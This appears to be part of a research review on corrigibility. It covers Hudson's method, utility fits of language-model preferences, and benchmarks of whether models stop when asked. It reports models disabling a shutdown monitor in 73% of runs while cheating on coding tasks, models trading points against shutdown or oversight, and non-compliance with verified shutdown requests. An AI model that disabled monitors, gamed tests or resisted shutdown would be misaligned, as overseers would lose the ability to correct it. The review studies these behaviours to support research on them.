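### Training an agent to accept updates

An agent that values its off-switch might try to protect that value from later training. This would help the value last but violate Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead aims to give an agent a goal that it will let people change.

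The method has three steps:

1. Add an extra choice to every action, so that the agent can accept or reject any update that people send. Rejecting is free. Shutdown counts as an update.
2. For each action, predict how well the *original* goal would do if the agent took that action and rejected updates.
3. Give the agent this predicted value as its reward, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives before the action takes effect.

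In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive. It can go straight to its target, or first press a button that blocks requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 1 from that, the request arrives half the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
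| Press the button first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.5 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. It has no reason to press the button, because the new reward treats it as if it could reject requests without any loss. It has no reason to provoke a request either, since it gets δ for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

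Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't directly value the agent keeping its own goal. Until someone requests an update, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursued it directly. The agent also lets people stop it halfway through an action.

Another of Hudson's theorems limits which goals can have this last property. If the agent has enough ways of making an interruption more or less likely, its reward must depend only on its situation and the action it selects, not on what happens next. Hudson calls such goals non-consequentialist. The agent still takes results into account, but only through the prediction it makes before acting.

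In Case B, the robot scores 9 on its original goal if it leaves the switch connected and 10 if it doesn't. The new rewards for accepting updates are 9 + δ and 10 + δ, so the robot disconnects its switch, though it would still accept any request that reached it. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and that an agent may also prevent shutdown as a side effect. He therefore recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, but in Case B the robot saves power by disrupting it. Designers could add a bonus of 2 for a working switch to the original goal. The robot would then keep the switch connected, because doing so would earn 11 + δ rather than 10 + δ.

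Hudson trained agents in two small grids. In the first, the agent passed two kinds of shutdown tile and was supposed to disable only the one that didn't belong to an authorised channel. Agents trained with his method usually did this. Agents that had ordinary rewards, received extra reward for updates, or had to accept authorised updates almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. His method came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for updates did nearly as well, but it often led agents to pass over ripe fruit to get updated.

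Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models had information that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they cheated about as often as before. This shows that models can follow a description of the goal, but not that training would instil it, because he changed only the prompt.

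### Training an agent to value people's options

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to give up part of its task score to keep a person's off-switch working. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a model could learn such a value, keep it through later training or apply it in new situations.

The closest experiment, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), trains language models to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. The method, Empower, needs only existing text, not human ratings or tasks with checkable answers. It is meant to produce assistants that leave important decisions to the person. On difficult programming questions, a simulated programmer working with such an assistant succeeded almost three times as often as one working with a model trained on examples in the usual way.

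This is encouraging for the general idea of rewarding a model for what people can do. But we learn little about off-switches from success at programming, because a programmer who never wants to stop the assistant loses nothing if it can't be stopped. As with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, gains in other things people can do might also make up for the loss of the switch.

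## Whether language models' choices fit one utility function

Researchers have also tested whether the choices of language models with ordinary training fit a single utility function over outcomes. If a model's choices do, that function should show how much the model values a working off-switch; otherwise, the model may not place a fixed value on one.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

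They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and chose these numbers to fit the answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time.

The researchers fixed the descriptions in advance and checked the utilities against choices they hadn't used for fitting. The test therefore avoids the emptiness problem, in which any behaviour fits some utility function. The fit improved steadily with model size.

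Several more specific measures also improved with model size. Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. They also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, these cycles appeared in under 1% of sampled triples. The researchers also tested whether a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, matched the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in larger models, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves.

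Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness, though, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences and may still pick at random. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, we would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then always picks it, as with the mint ice cream and the chocolate chips.

The utilities also predict free choices less well than forced ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

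Another experiment examined whether models would accept changes to their values. If a model preferred less poverty to a kayak, for example, the researchers described a future in which it had the opposite preference and measured its utility for that future. Larger models tended more strongly to rank the more drastic reversals lower, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as being less corrigible. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model could dislike a change and still tolerate it, which is enough to meet the first requirement of Soares and colleagues.

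*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and subject. However, the paper argues that there is a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

### Points against shutdown and oversight

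*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found much less order when eight models were offered a trade-off. In its game, a model is told to maximise its points and picks 1, 2 or 3, receiving that many points. But picking 3 also brings something the model might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings free time. Each model played each of the six versions 50 times at every severity.

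The severity at which a model would take the 3 points half the time varied widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 3 for shutdown and 4 for oversight, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 0.5 for shutdown and 8.5 for oversight. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice at every severity of shutdown, but avoided deletion almost as soon as the severity rose above 0. According to its fitted curve, GPT-4o took the 3 points only about 10% of the time in the shutdown version even at severity 0, which was meant as a control with no threat. GPT-4o may have been reacting to the mention of shutdown.

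Mikaelson and colleagues classified only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version as meaningfully coherent. They found weak trade-offs in 17 and none in 26. Their classification is too strict as a test of utility maximisation. An agent that cares far more about points than about shutdown will always pick the option with the most points. A utility function fits those choices perfectly, but the classification counts the agent as having no trade-off.

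A model that followed one utility function with some noise could also easily fail to count as coherent, because the classification requires its choices to move in one direction as the severity rises, without a single reversal. With 50 attempts at each severity, the observed rate will typically be about 7 percentage points above or below a true rate of 50%, so chance alone could produce a reversal.

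A model might be more averse to shutdown than to oversight only because shutdown prevents it from earning more points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. The results were paradoxical and didn't fit a purely strategic explanation.

These offers measure what a model will give up to avoid oversight or shutdown, but Case B requires measuring what it will give up to keep them possible.

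### One ranking or several

The noise in a model's answers may have a structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each item has one score and the same kind of random noise affects every item, choices should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

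In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition too often for chance to explain. The violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. In one moral dilemma, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

This test is stricter than counting circles, and stricter than the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows some outcomes to have more noise than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 3, 2 and 0, with standard deviations of 10, 0.5 and 0.5. B is then chosen over C 99.8% of the time, but A is chosen over C only 62% of the time, although A has the highest average. Unequal noise can't explain the circle in the moral dilemma, though, because in their model the item with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

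Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each of which is consistent. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Allowing several rankings usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as allowing one. Chawla and colleagues don't claim that the rankings exist as separate parts inside the model. Several rankings also needn't mean several sets of values, because they can come from confusion about a fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 cities by population in some rankings and 41st in another.

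An average utility could be misleading for such a model. Suppose a model values a connected switch at 3 units of output two thirds of the time and at 0 the rest of the time. The average is 2, which would be enough to keep the switch connected in Case B, but the model would disconnect it a third of the time.

### Noise or menu-dependence?

Choices between pairs can fit a utility function perfectly even if the agent's preferences depend on the menu. For example, when the robot with the careful and brisk work plans has only two options, it always takes the one that leaves people with more control. It therefore ranks the careful plan above the brisk one, and both above disconnecting the switch. It prefers the brisk plan only when all three options are available, so an experiment that offers only pairs can't detect that preference.

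Several studies have found that the list of options affects models' answers. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had GPT-4o and four other models rank the answers to exam questions. When they removed a wrong answer, GPT-4o's ranking of the remaining answers was about 80% similar to its original ranking. When they removed the right answer, the similarity fell to 66%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch in which decoys, options added to make another option look better, changed which products AI agents chose.

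Such results don't establish the menu-dependent preferences Sen described, because adding or removing an option also changes the position of the others. In the exam experiment, just swapping two answers changed GPT-4o's choice in about a third of pairs. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that order significantly affected 13 of 17 models when they chose between matched products. Wording also affects choices, and *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this effect varied drastically across 82 models from 11 families.

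Suppose a model has no preference between the careful and brisk plans and always picks the second option on the list. If the list is "careful, brisk", it picks the brisk plan. If we add "disconnect the switch" at the top, it picks the careful plan. Adding "repaint the cabinet" there would have the same effect, so the change comes from the order of the list, though it looks like a preference reversal caused by the option to disconnect the switch. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly warns that order bias undermines attempts to infer from a model's choices how it trades one feature against another.

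Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference in a forced choice by picking an option based on its position. When GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better. Cullen and colleagues also had to correct for order in their DReST experiments.

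In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) designed a test that separates the effect of adding an option from noise. They applied it to Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and gives a probability for each category. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, presented the options in every order, and repeated identical questions to measure how much the answers varied.

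Let Δ be the change in the log-odds between two options when a third is added. Let n₂ and n₃ be the differences between repeated measurements with two and three options. For each question, they calculated

Δ² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

If the third option has no effect, this averages to zero over many questions, because the second term cancels the noise in the first. For example, if Δ is 0.5, n₂ is 0.3 and n₃ is 0.4, the result is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, which corresponds to a systematic shift of about 0.35.

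Every type of added option shifted the odds between the other two, even a category from an unrelated subject that received at most 0.1% of the probability. On the two main sets of questions, the typical systematic shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.20 would turn even odds into 55 to 45.

This rules out random noise in Jev, but a systematic shift isn't necessarily a considered preference. Sen's guest has a reason to care whether another apple remains, whereas an unrelated category gives no reason to reconsider the other two. To find out whether a language model's choice between work plans depends on the menu for a reason, we could add three checks to the design:

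1. **Compare relevant and irrelevant additions.** If the model follows the robot's rule about control, adding "disconnect the switch" should change its choice, but adding "repaint the cabinet" should not.
2. **Remove any new information.** The prompt should state that the third option reveals nothing about the two plans, so that the case differs from the customer who learns about the kitchen from the frog's legs.
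3. **Predict new menus.** The rule implies that the model will disconnect the switch if it could also lock everyone out of the building. A mere habit of picking by position doesn't.

We also have to rule out a fixed mixture of rankings, which can change the odds between two options without any menu-dependence, as in the example of the dog, the cat and the feline. But such a mixture can't make an option more popular when another is added, because any ranking that puts the brisk plan first among three options also puts it first when one of the others is removed. If the brisk plan's share rises from 20% to 75% when disconnecting becomes possible, a fixed mixture of rankings can't explain the increase.

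### How often models stop when asked

The results of shutdown tests also depend on how the instructions are worded. In the 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, telling models to allow shutdown almost eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but not in Grok 4. According to Thorstad, Grok 4's resistance rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than the current task, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the three models they tested by giving clearer instructions. Thorstad also points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with nothing harmful at stake.

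*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers newer models and more situations. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recorded work on two sets of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and into real conversations with developers. They used six wordings at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and continuing to work all counted as non-compliance.

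Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third experiment, they hid 32 shutdown requests per model in files and other data that the model read during a task. The correct response was to ignore these requests.

| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with check | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, without check | Stopped for a hidden request |
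|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some non-compliance therefore seems to reflect reasonable doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 always stopped on Terminal-Bench when it could check the request, and almost never stopped for a hidden request. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, but usually did so for hidden requests too. Anyone, not just the overseer, can shut down a model that stops for every request.

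Doubt doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed the signature. Wording made a difference here too. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of requests that simply told it to stop, while the rate for all seven models was 0.3% when the request said the task had been cancelled.

The researchers also classified the reasons models gave. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first. These figures need some caution because Jev assigned the labels, and Rajput and colleagues found that its probabilities depend on which other labels are listed. As *ShutdownMod* acknowledges, a model's stated reason also doesn't establish why it acted as it did.

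### Stopping when asked and keeping the switch

A low rate of non-compliance shows that a model usually stops once a shutdown request reaches it. It may stop because it treats the request as evidence of danger, wants to respect people's wishes, or follows the latest instruction. None of these reasons requires the model to value being *able* to receive the request. For example, an agent trained by Hudson's method accepts every shutdown request that reaches it, but still disconnects its switch in Case B to save power.

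To test whether a model values keeping the shutdown option, we would have to offer it a choice before anyone asks it to stop. It could complete a task with a score of 9 and leave its operator's off-switch working, or score 10 and leave the switch disconnected. The prompt would state that the task is safe and that nobody will use the switch. We could then vary the difference in score to find the most points the model will give up to keep the switch working.

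We would need the same checks for order, wording and irrelevant features. If a model will also give up a point to keep a decorative lamp connected, then giving one up to keep an off-switch is weak evidence that it values off-switches in particular. We should also vary how certain the model is that its task is good, to check whether it keeps the switch only because the switch might be useful.
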